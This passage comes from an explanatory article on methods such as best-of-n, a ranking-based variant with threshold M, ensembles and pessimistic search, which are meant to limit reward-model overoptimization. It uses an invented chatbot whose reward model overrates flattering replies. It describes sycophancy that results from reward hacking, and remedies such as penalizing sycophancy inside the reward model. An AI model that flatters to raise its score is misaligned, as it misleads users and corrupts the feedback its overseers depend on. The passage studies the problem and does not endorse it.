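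They prove that the variant can achieve the same optimal win rate as best-of-n and that its guarantee doesn't get worse as the system draws more drafts. It is also simpler than the pessimistic search because it needs only a ranking of the drafts.

The designer still has to choose M, and setting it too high favors overrated replies, as drawing too many drafts does in best-of-n. In the invented chatbot, M = 2 discards the half of the drafts that are wrong and gives an average quality of 9.4, with flattery in 20% of replies. M = 10 keeps only the flattering replies, so quality falls to 7. M = 2 works unusually well here because exactly half of the drafts are wrong, a proportion a real designer wouldn't know. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where designers don't need protection against drawing too many drafts.

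### Bad proposals and familiar mistakes

All these methods choose among the policy's own proposals, so none can help when every proposal is bad. This happened with about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' test. When good replies exist but are very rare, a method that keeps the output close to the policy can make them harder to reach. The remedy is a better policy, or a search that builds new proposals instead of only selecting from the policy's.

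Ensembles, pessimism and caution also do little about a score that is wrong on answers like those in the training data. If all the reward models in an ensemble overrate flattery, for example, there is no disagreement to penalize. Caution's second network will have been trained on plenty of flattering replies and will predict them well, so they will receive little penalty.

Correcting an error in the score requires changing the score itself. Papadatos and Freedman did this by penalizing signs of sycophancy inside a reward model. Developers can also retrain a model on the mistakes they find, but Go programs that had learned to resist known attacks still lost to newly trained adversaries.
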